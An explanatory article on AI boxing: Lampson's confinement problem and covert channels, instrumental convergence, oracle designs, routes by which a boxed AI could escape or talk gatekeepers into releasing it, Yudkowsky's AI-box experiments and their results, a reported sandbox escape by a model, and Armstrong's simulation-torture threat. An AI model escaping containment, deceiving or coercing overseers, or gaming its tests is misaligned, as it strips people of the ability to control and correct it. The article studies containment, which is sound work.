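# AI boxing: the AI-box experiments, nested simulations and systems that release themselves

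## What is an AI box, and how could an AI get out of one?

AI boxing means confining an artificial intelligence so that it can affect the world only through channels its makers control. The idea comes from debates about AI systems that might outthink the people who run them, and whose goals those people cannot yet vouch for. Boxing is meant to keep such a system from doing harm until someone knows whether it is safe. Researchers also call this containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all these terms as synonyms.

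An AI box could be a computer in a locked room, with no network connection and no control over any machinery. Its only link to the outside world is a terminal, where it can print text and read what someone types. One person sits at the terminal and could choose to connect the computer to the internet.

The locked door, the missing cable and the text-only terminal together make up the *box*, the set of barriers that limits what an AI can affect and what information passes in or out. The *gatekeeper* is whoever has the power to let the AI out. Here it is the person at the terminal, but it could also be a committee or a program. Getting out without the gatekeeper's permission is an *escape*, and getting out with it is a *release*. An AI that gets permission by lying has still been released, but one that talks a night janitor with a phone into helping it has escaped, because the janitor had no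 authority to let it out. The janitor example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who devised the AI-box experiments in 2002.

The machine in the locked room is also an *oracle*, an AI confined to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes it as an AI without physical manipulators that people can reach only by text message. A *sandbox*, which is much more common, is an isolated computing environment in which people run or test a program. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) points out that in current work on AI agents, the word can also mean a simulated environment in which a language model imitates the tools and surroundings, but this second kind of sandbox is not a barrier.

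### An older problem: programs that leak

Computer scientists worried about untrustworthy programs long before there were AIs that needed confining. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, such as a firm that feeds its payroll into a hired tax program. If the program does the job badly, the customer at least has the wrong answers as evidence. But if it does the job perfectly and secretly sends the payroll to its owner, the customer will probably never find out. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

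The obvious leaks go through storage, as when the program writes the data to a file that the program's owner can open later. Lampson worried more about two other routes. One was the legitimate channel, an output the program has to send anyway, such as the bill for its services, whose figures can carry a coded message. The other was the covert channel, a side effect that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program that varies how hard it works changes the speed of the whole computer, and a second program can read the pattern by measuring that speed. Such a channel may be slow and noisy, but Lampson observed that suitable coding will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

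His first rule against leaks was total isolation, meaning that a confined program may not call any other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. Under his fallback rule, which he named transitivity, if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. Nothing can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it to find and block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much can leak.

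Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied Lampson's problem to AI and called it the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". Most of Lampson's analysis still applies, but the recipient of the message is different. Lampson's dishonest program has an accomplice outside who is waiting for the data. A boxed AI may not have an accomplice, but it may be able to turn the gatekeeper who reads its output into one. So a designer has to worry about how a message affects its reader as well as what information it leaks.

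### Why an AI might want out, and why anyone would build the box

An AI could have reason to escape its box even if it doesn't resent being there. The usual argument for this, called instrumental convergence, comes from Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that whatever a system's final goal is, certain intermediate goals will help it get there. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, gathering resources and information, and keeping one's options open. Survival is on the list because a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains. A boxed system's gatekeeper can switch it off, rewrite its goals, and limit its hardware and data. For a great many final goals, then, a plan that starts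 with getting out will look better than one that starts with staying.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes how an AI could have a reason to escape even if nobody had suggested it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental tasks.) In the example, a system about as capable as a very clever human has only one objective, a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. The system would treat bugs in the game as part of its world, just like running and jumping. Human players have already used such bugs to skip levels and even run their own code. With the same tricks, the system could set its score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game can store. If the software around the game accepted larger numbers, the system would have a reason to break into that too. After breaking out of the game and then that software,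 raising its score each time, it would be running on an ordinary server, where it might discover the internet and other copies of the game whose scores it could raise.

Philosophers have recently attacked one step in the general argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if certain things would help with most goals, it does not simply follow that most agents will pursue them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives as a reason that an agent may have several final goals. An assistant might care about both finishing a report and obeying its operators. Staying switched on against their wishes would serve the first goal and defeat the second, so nobody can say what the assistant will do without knowing its goals and how much weight each one has.

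This seems logically right, and it means that we should guard against an AI wanting to get out, but not predict that every AI will. It weakens the case for a box less, because the people who want one are assumed not to know yet what the system's goals are or how it weighs them. Babcock and colleagues argued roughly this in 2017, saying that even if the thesis about convergent goals is false, it may serve as an upper bound on how hard containment could be.

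In 2016, Babcock and colleagues saw testing as the main use for a container. A careful team will test a new system before relying on it, but if the system is capable enough, the test is itself a risk. They noted that a system which knows about the test will probably want to pass it, even if the test is for a property the system lacks, and may also want control of the test environment. An experiment to find out whether testing is safe may therefore be unsafe itself. A container should let the team run it anyway and believe the result, which requires logs that the AI cannot rewrite and hardware that the team can restore to its original state afterwards. Babcock and colleagues did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) permanently. They wanted time to build systems that would not need a box because those systems had learned to further what people value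 and did not resist correction.

Another of Armstrong's reasons was that a physical box, however imperfect, takes away every method of escape that depends on machinery, which he considered a definite achievement. He also thought that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe free-roaming AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want a free-roaming AI to hold their own values and would never agree on one, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

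### Safety against usefulness

Even in a perfect box, an AI can still act on the world through its answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. In their simple model, the AI, called an oracle, receives a question and chooses one output from a list. Most of the outputs are ordinary answers, but at least one, labelled *e*, would eventually lead someone to let the oracle out, perhaps because it contains a bribe, a threat, or advice with consequences that the reader does not foresee. Getting out brings the highest reward available, so an oracle that maximises its reward will choose *e* whatever the question was. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and the model gives no evidence that such an output exists for any real gatekeeper. It does show that if one exists, sealing the machine more tightly cannot help.

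If the operators instead switch the oracle off after each answer, before anybody reads it, the oracle gains nothing from manipulating people or from answering well. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the result "totally useless".

An AI can also influence events without bad intent, as a toy experiment of theirs shows. A simple neural network forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and customers react to the forecasts. Each company ends up with 70 percent of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast, and for which the network predicts 6, earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so announcing the forecast makes it wrong.

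Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains nothing by swaying readers. On a small, random share of occasions, the answer stays hidden and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. The reward is *R* = *I*·*S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value of the quantity being estimated, *o* is the oracle's answer, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate. This method limits people to questions that an automatic system can later score, and the answers describe only what happens if nobody sees them. In the company experiment, the network's error fell to zero for the hidden forecasts but stayed above zero for the published ones.

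Another approach is to make the channel so narrow that nothing dangerous can pass through it. *Boxed AI*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, considers a box that reports only whether a machine has proved a theorem that people specified beforehand. Such a box might well be safe, and it would be useful to mathematicians. But the entry is concerned with using boxed AI to change the course of larger events, and it identifies no way to do that with certified theorems. It describes the central difficulty of boxing as finding a channel that the AI cannot use to manipulate its operators but that still carries information that matters on that scale.

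In 2016, Babcock and colleagues graded containment by how much it hinders the people who use it. *Light* containment is about as inconvenient as adopting a new software library. *Medium* containment noticeably slows the work or the system, and *heavy* containment, such as allowing the AI only a few multiple-choice answers, severely limits what anyone can do with the AI. Only the heavy measures have some theoretical guarantee behind them, but a team in a race will refuse them because a rival with a looser box would overtake it.

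### Three ways out

The most familiar way out is to break the barrier, through a flaw in the software or hardware that holds the AI or a channel that nobody thought to close. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of security flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. In April 2026, testers asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to try to leave its sandbox in a controlled exercise, and *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) reports that the model succeeded. Most proposals for stronger isolation aim to block this route.

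An AI can also get out without breaking any barrier, by persuading the gatekeeper to release it. It might argue, plead, promise, threaten or deceive. Yudkowsky's games, in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, deal only with this possibility. LessWrong's introductory entry reduces the challenge of boxing to keeping the AI from acting on the world and keeping it from convincing someone to let it out.

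People might also let the AI out because they want what it offers, even if nobody finds a flaw in the box and the AI persuades no one. Armstrong warned in 2013 that an oracle might become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, and in a story by Carl Feynman, popular demand leads to the AI's release. A gatekeeper who resists every argument may still face pressure from an employer, customers and competitors. *Why can't we just build an "oracle AI" whose only goal is to answer questions?*, a page for newcomers to AI safety, says it is unlikely that anyone would keep a powerful oracle boxed, because recent developers have been willing to connect their systems to the internet. In practice, persuasion and demand can combine. An AI might persuade its gatekeeper by describing the diseases it could cure, but if it has already cured a few, patients' families may demand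 its release with little prompting.

The discussion so far has treated the boxed AI as one mind. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) notes that arguments from instrumental convergence usually do the same, picturing a "unitary optimizer" whose single goal determines everything else. A *unitary agent* of this kind is like a home cook who chooses the dish, cooks it and decides when it is ready. A *modular system* is built of separate components that pass work to one another, like a restaurant kitchen where some people chop and fry and the head chef decides whether a plate may leave. In a modular boxed system, one part can do the work of getting out while another decides whether the system may come out.

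## How were the AI-box experiments run, and who won?

In an AI-box experiment, one player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper. They talk only by typing, and the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper agrees to let the AI out. Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002. He and a handful of others have since won several games as the AI and lost several too. The wins surprised many people who heard about them.

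### The argument behind the game

Yudkowsky argued about boxing on Extropians and SL4, two email lists about future technology where the idea that an AI might talk its way out was already circulating. An Extropians message from about October 2000 said that people could not contain an AI much smarter than themselves, partly because it could convince them to let it out.

On 6 July 2002, in a message titled *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky described how conversations about boxing an AI usually went. One speaker suggests keeping the AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they believe it is safe. The other replies that this might hold an AI less clever than people, but that a transhuman AI, one that thinks faster and better than a human, would make its gatekeepers want to let it out. The first speaker can't see how, since a gatekeeper can always say no. The second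 then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay the first speaker $10 if the AI is still in its box at the end.

On his page of rules, Yudkowsky calls both claims in the dispute very strong. He held that a transhuman "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". His opponents said they couldn't imagine "how even a real transhuman AI could persuade" them, at least after they had made up their minds.

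No transhuman takes part in the game, so it bears directly only on the second claim. When list member Michael Wiik called the idea ridiculous and asked what it would prove, Yudkowsky answered that people kept saying they could not imagine any words that would persuade them, and the experiment was meant to show that they were wrong.

Colin Hales (2002) objected instead that an AI that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been boxed in the first place. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to propose a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or to train the AI in contact with the world and box it afterwards. Neither would help if humans could not keep the AI in. Hales remained unconvinced. He thought an AI raised in isolation would learn mostly about isolation and deprivation, and would be worth fearing for that reason.

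### The rules

For the first two games, the players agreed on only two rules, a two-hour minimum and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game. He says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games, and wished he had thought to specify the gatekeeper's rules.

The players use a private text channel, because the claim concerns a text-only terminal. The gatekeeper must keep talking for a minimum time that both agree on beforehand, so turning away to listen to music is not allowed. Yudkowsky advised AI players to ask for at least two hours, since typing may be slower than they expect. The minimum binds only the gatekeeper, and the AI player can continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. Unless the AI player concedes, the AI cannot lose before the time is up, so a gatekeeper can't declare at the start that any plea for freedom will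 get the AI's hardware destroyed.

The AI may offer the gatekeeper anything within the story, but the person playing the AI may not offer anything in real life. Promising the other player $100 afterwards, or hiring thugs to threaten them, might well succeed, but Yudkowsky wasn't testing real bribes or threats. He allowed one real payment, which he called the handicap. The AI player pays this sum if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box, which gives the gatekeeper a small reason to refuse.

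The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to another question doesn't count. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine or grants a limited internet connection hasn't released the AI either, even though a real AI could use either one to escape. Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI could take over a person's mind, which requires much more than fooling them. The rule also makes the game harder for a human player than the same conversation would be for a real AI.

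A single gatekeeper has both the ability and the right to let the AI out. The gatekeeper may ask the AI to rebut advice from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or make the AI appear before an imaginary committee. The game tests one person's resolve because the opponents had made a claim about their own resolve. Yudkowsky left versions with several gatekeepers for other people to try.

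A gatekeeper could also try to stall by demanding something that nobody can act out, such as a cure for cancer. To prevent this, the AI player decides the result of every test in the story. If the AI says "here's a cure", it has provided one, and if the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. The AI player also decides what the gatekeeper finds when inspecting the AI's source code, because the protocol assumes an AI advanced enough to rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. The AI player may also decide how the AI's makers built it.

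The gatekeeper does not have to care about any of this. "I don't care how you were built, I'm not letting you out" is a legitimate answer. The rules let gatekeepers say no every time, as they had said they could. They can resist with logical or illogical arguments, drop out of character, or refuse to be convinced, as long as they keep talking.

The AI player may lie and ignore the usual ethical limits on persuasion, because a real gatekeeper could not know whether the AI was honest. Even a phone call outside the game to vouch for the AI may be a tactic. If a real-life emergency requires the players to trust each other, the AI player can concede.

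Wiik had asked what would stop an AI player from lying about everything, starting with the agreement to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper has the last word on what the protocol permits, and that the AI player wins only if the gatekeeper tells the public about the release. An AI player could cheat only with the gatekeeper's consent, and Yudkowsky thought that getting this consent would itself show something.

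The rules do not try to give both players an equal chance. When the researcher Anders Sandberg proposed trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky was interested but asked him to report it as role-playing, since a role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance of winning. If the AI's side had turned out to have no chance in the experiment, Yudkowsky wrote, that would have been a fair answer to the question.

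### Why the conversations stay secret

Under the protocol, neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. On 9 July 2002, a list member asked to see the conversations, and Yudkowsky refused. He didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that it wouldn't have convinced them. He thought that if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to believe that it couldn't happen to them. According to the protocol, secrecy also frees the players from worrying about later embarrassment over the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's obstinacy.

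A game from 2015 lets us check Yudkowsky's prediction, because the players published most of the conversation. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes winning as the AI and links to the logs, with the gatekeeper's consent. The first reader quoted under the article recalled Yudkowsky's worry and then confirmed it, saying that a gatekeeper who shared the reader's concerns about an unfriendly AI would never have acted that way. But the same reader found the log very convincing evidence that *somebody* would let a boxed AI out. Another reader argued that publishing the conversation made a release seem far more plausible than secrecy did. pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would oppose publication, but he said by email that this was a mistake.

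Datawitch gives a more personal reason for secrecy in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024). Datawitch admits to having said many things during the game that they would not want on LessWrong. Without the expectation of privacy, the conversation would probably have gone differently.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders have only the players' word for what happened. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, one poster asked why anyone should believe that the games had happened at all. Another, Arenamontanus, replied that he knew some of the people involved and that they were very sincere, but that someone ought to do the experiment properly and publish it, preferably with full transcripts. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted third party read the log and report only a few facts, such as whether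 the AI player bribed the gatekeeper. Some players in 2013 had already done something close to this.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with a handicap of $10. He let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean played in July for $20. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that the second gatekeeper knew about the first release but did not accept it as proof. Yudkowsky asked him whether he really believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. After thinking seriously, the man said he could not imagine anything it could say that would. He also let Yudkowsky out, but only after more than two hours, and Yudkowsky later estimated that the game lasted about four.

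Hal Finney (2002), a cryptographer who read the Extropians list, was impressed but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he wanted to know why they wanted to keep the AI in the box and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He proposed a public conversation with the gatekeeper before each game, in which other people could ask such questions and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in. Anyone could read the transcript. If a gatekeeper who had sounded immovable then let the AI out, the result would impress people much more.

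This was a good proposal because it would have given outsiders some evidence without exposing the game itself. Yudkowsky called it very interesting, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to his page of rules. In his essay, he mentions no such session before the later games.

In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a transhuman AI would persuade them. He relaxed it when people began to offer him thousands of dollars. One person offered $5,000 if he could convince them to let him out, so the gatekeeper would now pay the AI player. Yudkowsky thought these people were curious rather than sincerely convinced, but he was tempted. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games sometime between 2002 and 2008. He won the first and lost the next two. Forum members later identified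 the gatekeepers as Carl Shulman, who released him, and Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who did not.

He then stopped playing. He wrote that he had made a desperate effort and lost anyway, that it wrecked him for that day and the next, and that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his methods is that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

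### Other players

Justin Corwin played far more often than anyone else, apparently in or before July 2002. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, reports 26 trials. He set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. The entry says Corwin's gatekeepers let him out in many of the trials but not all, and gives no number. A reader commenting on *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) recalled that, in what seem to be the same trials, everyone released the AI except one fundamentalist Christian woman, who considered the whole field of artificial intelligence immoral. The reader described this memory as "extremely fallible".

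The fullest reports come from Tuxedage, the LessWrong user who wrote that 2013 article. In January 2013, Tuxedage played the AI and lost to the gatekeeper Leotal, who held out for six hours, according to a later opponent. About seven months later, he played the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider. Halfway through, he began trying to persuade the AI to stay in its box, and Fjoelsvider conceded after 80 minutes.

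For his next game as the AI, Tuxedage changed the rules. He complained that Yudkowsky's version let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or browse Facebook during the game. His rules require the gatekeeper to consider what the AI says, reply to it, and do nothing else during the game. This puts more pressure on the gatekeeper, so it is somewhat easier for the AI to win than under Yudkowsky's rules.

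Tuxedage's opponent, SoundLogic, was a stranger who had won every previous game as gatekeeper. SoundLogic paid $20 to play and another $40 when he lost, all of which went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works. Leotal read the log and confirmed that both players had kept to the rules. When asked later, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought he no longer stood by his decision to release the AI. He described it as a phase that Tuxedage had induced and that had lasted quite a while.

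Tuxedage received many challenges and accepted the two highest bids to find out whether his earlier wins came from skill or luck. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013) reports that he lost both games. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid another $750 if he had released Tuxedage. The first, Alexei, worried that an AI player who controlled the facts of the story could invent one that forced a release, so the two agreed that the gatekeeper would control the facts instead. Alexei held out for two and a half hours. He came close to losing a couple of times and believed he would have lost under the original rules. The other gatekeeper, who chose to stay anonymous, lasted five hours. He had studied Tuxedage's earlier reports and used deception of his own. Alexei read the log of that game and vouched for it.

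Before these games, Tuxedage asked his opponents about their motives and expectations, and he published the answers afterwards. This was the closest anyone came to Finney's proposal, though the questioning was not public. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1 percent chance of winning, raised it to 10 percent after hearing stories about his previous games, and lost. Alexei gave him 2 percent and the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1 percent, while Tuxedage rated his own chances in those two games at 90 and 85 percent. Neither side predicted the results very well.

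Tuxedage gives his record as three wins and three losses, but the games he describes add up to two wins and three losses. Of those, he won his one game as gatekeeper and one of his four games as the AI.

pinkgothic played under Tuxedage's rules in about May 2015, for no money. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, estimated the AI's chance of winning at zero and let it out anyway. Part of the log is missing, and the two players reconstructed it from memory shortly afterwards.

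Datawitch had at first dismissed a challenge from a housemate, Ra, because losing seemed impossible. They did not announce the game in advance, and they played from separate rooms over Discord. They bet no money, because a sum large enough to matter to Datawitch would have been too much for Ra. Datawitch gave in after about four hours. In *Gatekeeper Victory: AI Box Reflection*, another AI player describes devising a new strategy and losing to a gatekeeper called DaemonicSigil.

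### What playing took out of people

Most of the detailed accounts describe hard work. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic's opinions and personality, then spent several hours writing a script with 30 to 40 possible approaches, though he knew he would have time for eight at most. During the game, his palms sweated and he had trouble typing at full speed. Afterwards, he spent nearly as long again making sure SoundLogic was all right. He worked hardest to beat Alexei, and losing upset him for days. He wrote that ignoring ethics for the sake of winning had trained him to think in very unpleasant ways.

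pinkgothic expected to lose but still bought two books on human reasoning, drafted arguments the day before, and played from a closet furnished with a lamp, pillows and a bottle of Coke. Gatekeepers could find the game just as tiring. Datawitch compared it to a "social marathon" and, after typing the words of release, lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked at the door.

### The results

In the table, "released" means the gatekeeper let the AI out, and "held" means the AI was still in its box at the end.

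| Year | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes | Rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | AI player pays $10 if held | Two-hour minimum, secrecy | Released |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | AI player pays $20 if held | Two-hour minimum, secrecy | Released after about 4 hours |
| About 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 trials with people he approached | None reported | No time limit | Released in many, held in some |
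| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | Two-hour minimum, secrecy | Released |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Two-hour minimum, secrecy | Held |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Two-hour minimum, secrecy | Held |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | None reported | Yudkowsky's | Held |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | None reported | Yudkowsky's | Held; AI player conceded |
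| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Gatekeeper pays $20, plus $40 if released | Tuxedage's | Released |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Gatekeeper pays $300, plus $750 if released | Tuxedage's, but gatekeeper controls the facts | Held |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Gatekeeper pays $300, plus $750 if released | Tuxedage's | Held after 5 hours |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Tuxedage's; log published | Released |
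| 2015 or later | A LessWrong user | DaemonicSigil | None reported | Not reported | Held |
| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Yudkowsky's, with small changes | Released after about 4 hours |

Many games were never written up, and most of those may be wins for the gatekeeper. No separate reports exist of SoundLogic's earlier victories, and at least two readers of Datawitch's account mention in passing that they once won as gatekeepers. One of them suspected that people rarely bother to report a win they had expected.

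## What do the experiments show about persuasion?

People arguing about the AI-box games tend to confuse two claims: that nothing an AI typed could persuade them to open the box, and that a gatekeeper who talks to a clever enough AI will usually let it out. A single release is enough to show that the first isn't safe to assume. Supporting the second would require a failure rate, which nobody can get from these games.

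### What a single release proves

Nathan Russell let Yudkowsky out of the box in March 2002. Strictly, this shows only that Russell could be persuaded, and anyone else can reply that they are not Russell. David McFadzean said more or less that, and then let Yudkowsky out too. The releases undermine the reasoning that made such people confident, which was that no argument could persuade them because they could not imagine one that would.

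Gatekeepers' confidence was also a poor predictor of the outcome in the later games. Some who thought the AI had little or no chance of persuading them held out, but others who were about as confident released it. A lab could not identify reliable gatekeepers by asking candidates how confident they are.

People who defend the games treat them as an existence proof. If a human can sometimes talk their way out in a few hours, we can't dismiss the possibility that a much better persuader could too. This seems right, but the rules let the human playing the AI decide the result of every test in the story, a power that a real AI might lack. A real gatekeeper who received a supposed cure for cancer could send it to a laboratory and wait. Yudkowsky justified the rule by arguing that an advanced AI could disguise its own workings, which is plausible for its source code but much less so for a drug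 trial that other people run. Alexei, a gatekeeper who took this power away from the AI player, thought he would have lost without the change.

### Why the games give no failure rate

Yudkowsky won three of his five games, or 60 percent. With so few games, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for his chance of winning runs from about 15 percent to about 95 percent, so the record doesn't show whether the box would usually hold or usually fail. At the lower end of that interval, he would win three or more games out of five only about once in forty attempts, and at the upper end he would win three or fewer about equally rarely.

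With the other players' games added, thirteen games have a known result, and six of them ended in release. This excludes Justin Corwin's trials, for which no count survives. The same calculation gives an interval of about 19 to 75 percent, but it assumes that every game has the same chance of release and that every game is on record. These thirteen differ in their players, rules and stakes, and gatekeepers who won probably often told nobody. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about a hundred games under fixed rules, with gatekeepers chosen at random and every result published.

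Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page of rules and leaves readers to decide, based on their own philosophy of science, whether that is better than no evidence. He never claimed to have measured a success rate.

Even a 15 percent failure rate would be terrible for a containment method, but that rate would apply to volunteers playing against Yudkowsky under his rules. A lab's gatekeepers would work under different rules, so their failure rate could differ.

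### Objections to the game

A gatekeeper who gave in to Yudkowsky in 2002 lost only $10 or $20. A real one would believe that giving in might get people killed, and might hold out longer. Yudkowsky's record is weak evidence for this. He won both of the games played for those small sums and only one of the three played for thousands of dollars, but if stakes made no difference and his three wins fell among the five games at random, he would have won both small games three times in ten. The opponents also differed, since Yudkowsky took the first two to be sincerely convinced and the later three to be mostly curious. Real stakes would also make the AI's offers more tempting. Refusing a cure for cancer in a game harms nobody, but a real gatekeeper might have a sick child who needs it.

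The results may also depend on who plays. People who volunteer to argue with a pretend superintelligence for two hours already take the idea seriously, and they probably enjoy arguments. By default, Yudkowsky's protocol also asks the gatekeeper to play someone who knows the AI project intimately. A lab could look for stubborn, incurious people instead. One reader remembered a single holdout from Corwin's trials, a woman who thought the whole field immoral, but someone with her views is unlikely to apply for the job. An AI company will probably draw its gatekeepers from its own staff, who are much more like the volunteers than like her.

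Secrecy does more harm to the evidence, because without a transcript outsiders cannot tell whether an AI player won with an argument that works only in a game, such as the suggestion that a reported release would make the public take AI risk seriously. The protocol bars real-world considerations, which should rule out that argument, but outsiders cannot check whether players followed it. Yudkowsky suggested that players announce each game publicly in advance and that a losing gatekeeper digitally sign the result. A signature proves who reported the release, but not why the gatekeeper gave in. The log that pinkgothic published in 2015, and Leotal's reading of the SoundLogic log, make it reasonable to believe that at least some gatekeepers gave in within the rules. Secrecy also makes the games a poor model of real gatekeeping, because a lab could train its gatekeepers on transcripts of earlier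 attempts, while most gatekeepers in the games had no such preparation.

The rules about talking bias the game most clearly. The gatekeeper can neither leave early nor ask a friend, so an AI player can win by making the conversation so unpleasant that the gatekeeper gives in to end it, or by piling up arguments too long for one person to analyse. A real gatekeeper could leave and think about the arguments overnight. Yudkowsky designed the rules to match his opponents' claims about themselves, and someone who can "always just say no" should not need a colleague. That makes the rules a good test of the claim, but a lab has no reason to make one person guard its AI alone.

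Yudkowsky listed variants that come closer to good practice. In one, the AI must convince a whole committee or a majority of it. In another, each member is able to free the AI alone but is allowed to do so only jointly with the others. The AI can speak to each member in secret, and members may report these conversations truthfully or falsely. In a third, an outside judge reads the chat, and the AI also wins if it gets a gatekeeper to accept a Trojan horse. None of the games in the table used any of these variants. If three gatekeepers each independently had an even chance of giving in, requiring all three to agree would cut the chance of release to one in eight. But an argument that persuades one engineer may well persuade colleagues with the same training, in which case the extra gatekeepers add little protection.

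These objections all suggest that the games exaggerate the danger, but the AI player's limits suggest that the games also understate it. The player was human, got tired, and usually had only a few hours. A deployed system might talk to its gatekeepers every working day. If each day carried an independent 1 percent chance of release, the chance of at least one release in a hundred days would be 63 percent. The figure would be lower if gatekeepers grew harder to persuade with practice.

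### The AI that boxes its gatekeeper

Most of the arguments that won games are secret, but in February 2010 Stuart Armstrong published a famous argument for opening the box as a very short story, *The AI in a box boxes you*. The entry *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists the threat in the story among the more speculative ways for an AI to escape.

In the story, an AI behind a text terminal has failed to persuade its gatekeeper, Dave, who is about to leave. The AI says that unless Dave lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. It adds that every copy will start in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and relive his experiences since then, and that only the copies who refuse to let it out will be tortured. Then it asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

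Suppose the AI runs *N* such copies. If Dave can't tell whether he is the original or one of the copies, he might treat each possibility as equally likely, which gives him a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being the original. With three million copies, this is about one in three million. Refusing now looks almost certain to lead to torture, so a selfish Dave would open the box whatever he thought of the AI.

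The first doubt is whether the AI can make the copies. It has seen only what Dave typed, which is very little to rebuild a mind from. The torture it describes would also require simulating three billion years of experience on hardware small enough to keep in a box. Dave can't quite rule out being a crude copy with invented memories, since a crude copy might not notice. But he has only the AI's word that it can do any of this, and it has an obvious motive to lie.

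Philosophers also dispute the equal odds. Adam Elga defended them with a similar case, in which Dr Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr Evil should surrender, because he should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this kind usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A person rolling a fair die faces risk, because the odds are known. Someone with no idea of the odds faces uncertainty, and splitting their belief evenly is more precise than their evidence justifies. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases. If he is right, Dave may still wonder whether he is a copy, but he has no basis for the one-in-three-million figure.

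The threat is weak even if we assume that the AI can make perfect copies of Dave and that he is probably one of them. The copies will decide whatever the original decides, but only the original can release the AI, because the copies have no real box to open. If they all agree, the world gets a free AI that tortures people to get its way, whereas refusing keeps it in the box. An AI that could copy Dave perfectly would also know his answer in advance, so it would have no reason to threaten him if he would respond by switching it off. Carrying out the torture after he refused would also gain it nothing. A gatekeeper can therefore protect himself by committing beforehand to switch the AI off if it makes such a threat. This protection is incomplete, because an AI might commit itself to punishing refusal whatever the consequences, and it is unclear who wins when both sides have committed themselves.

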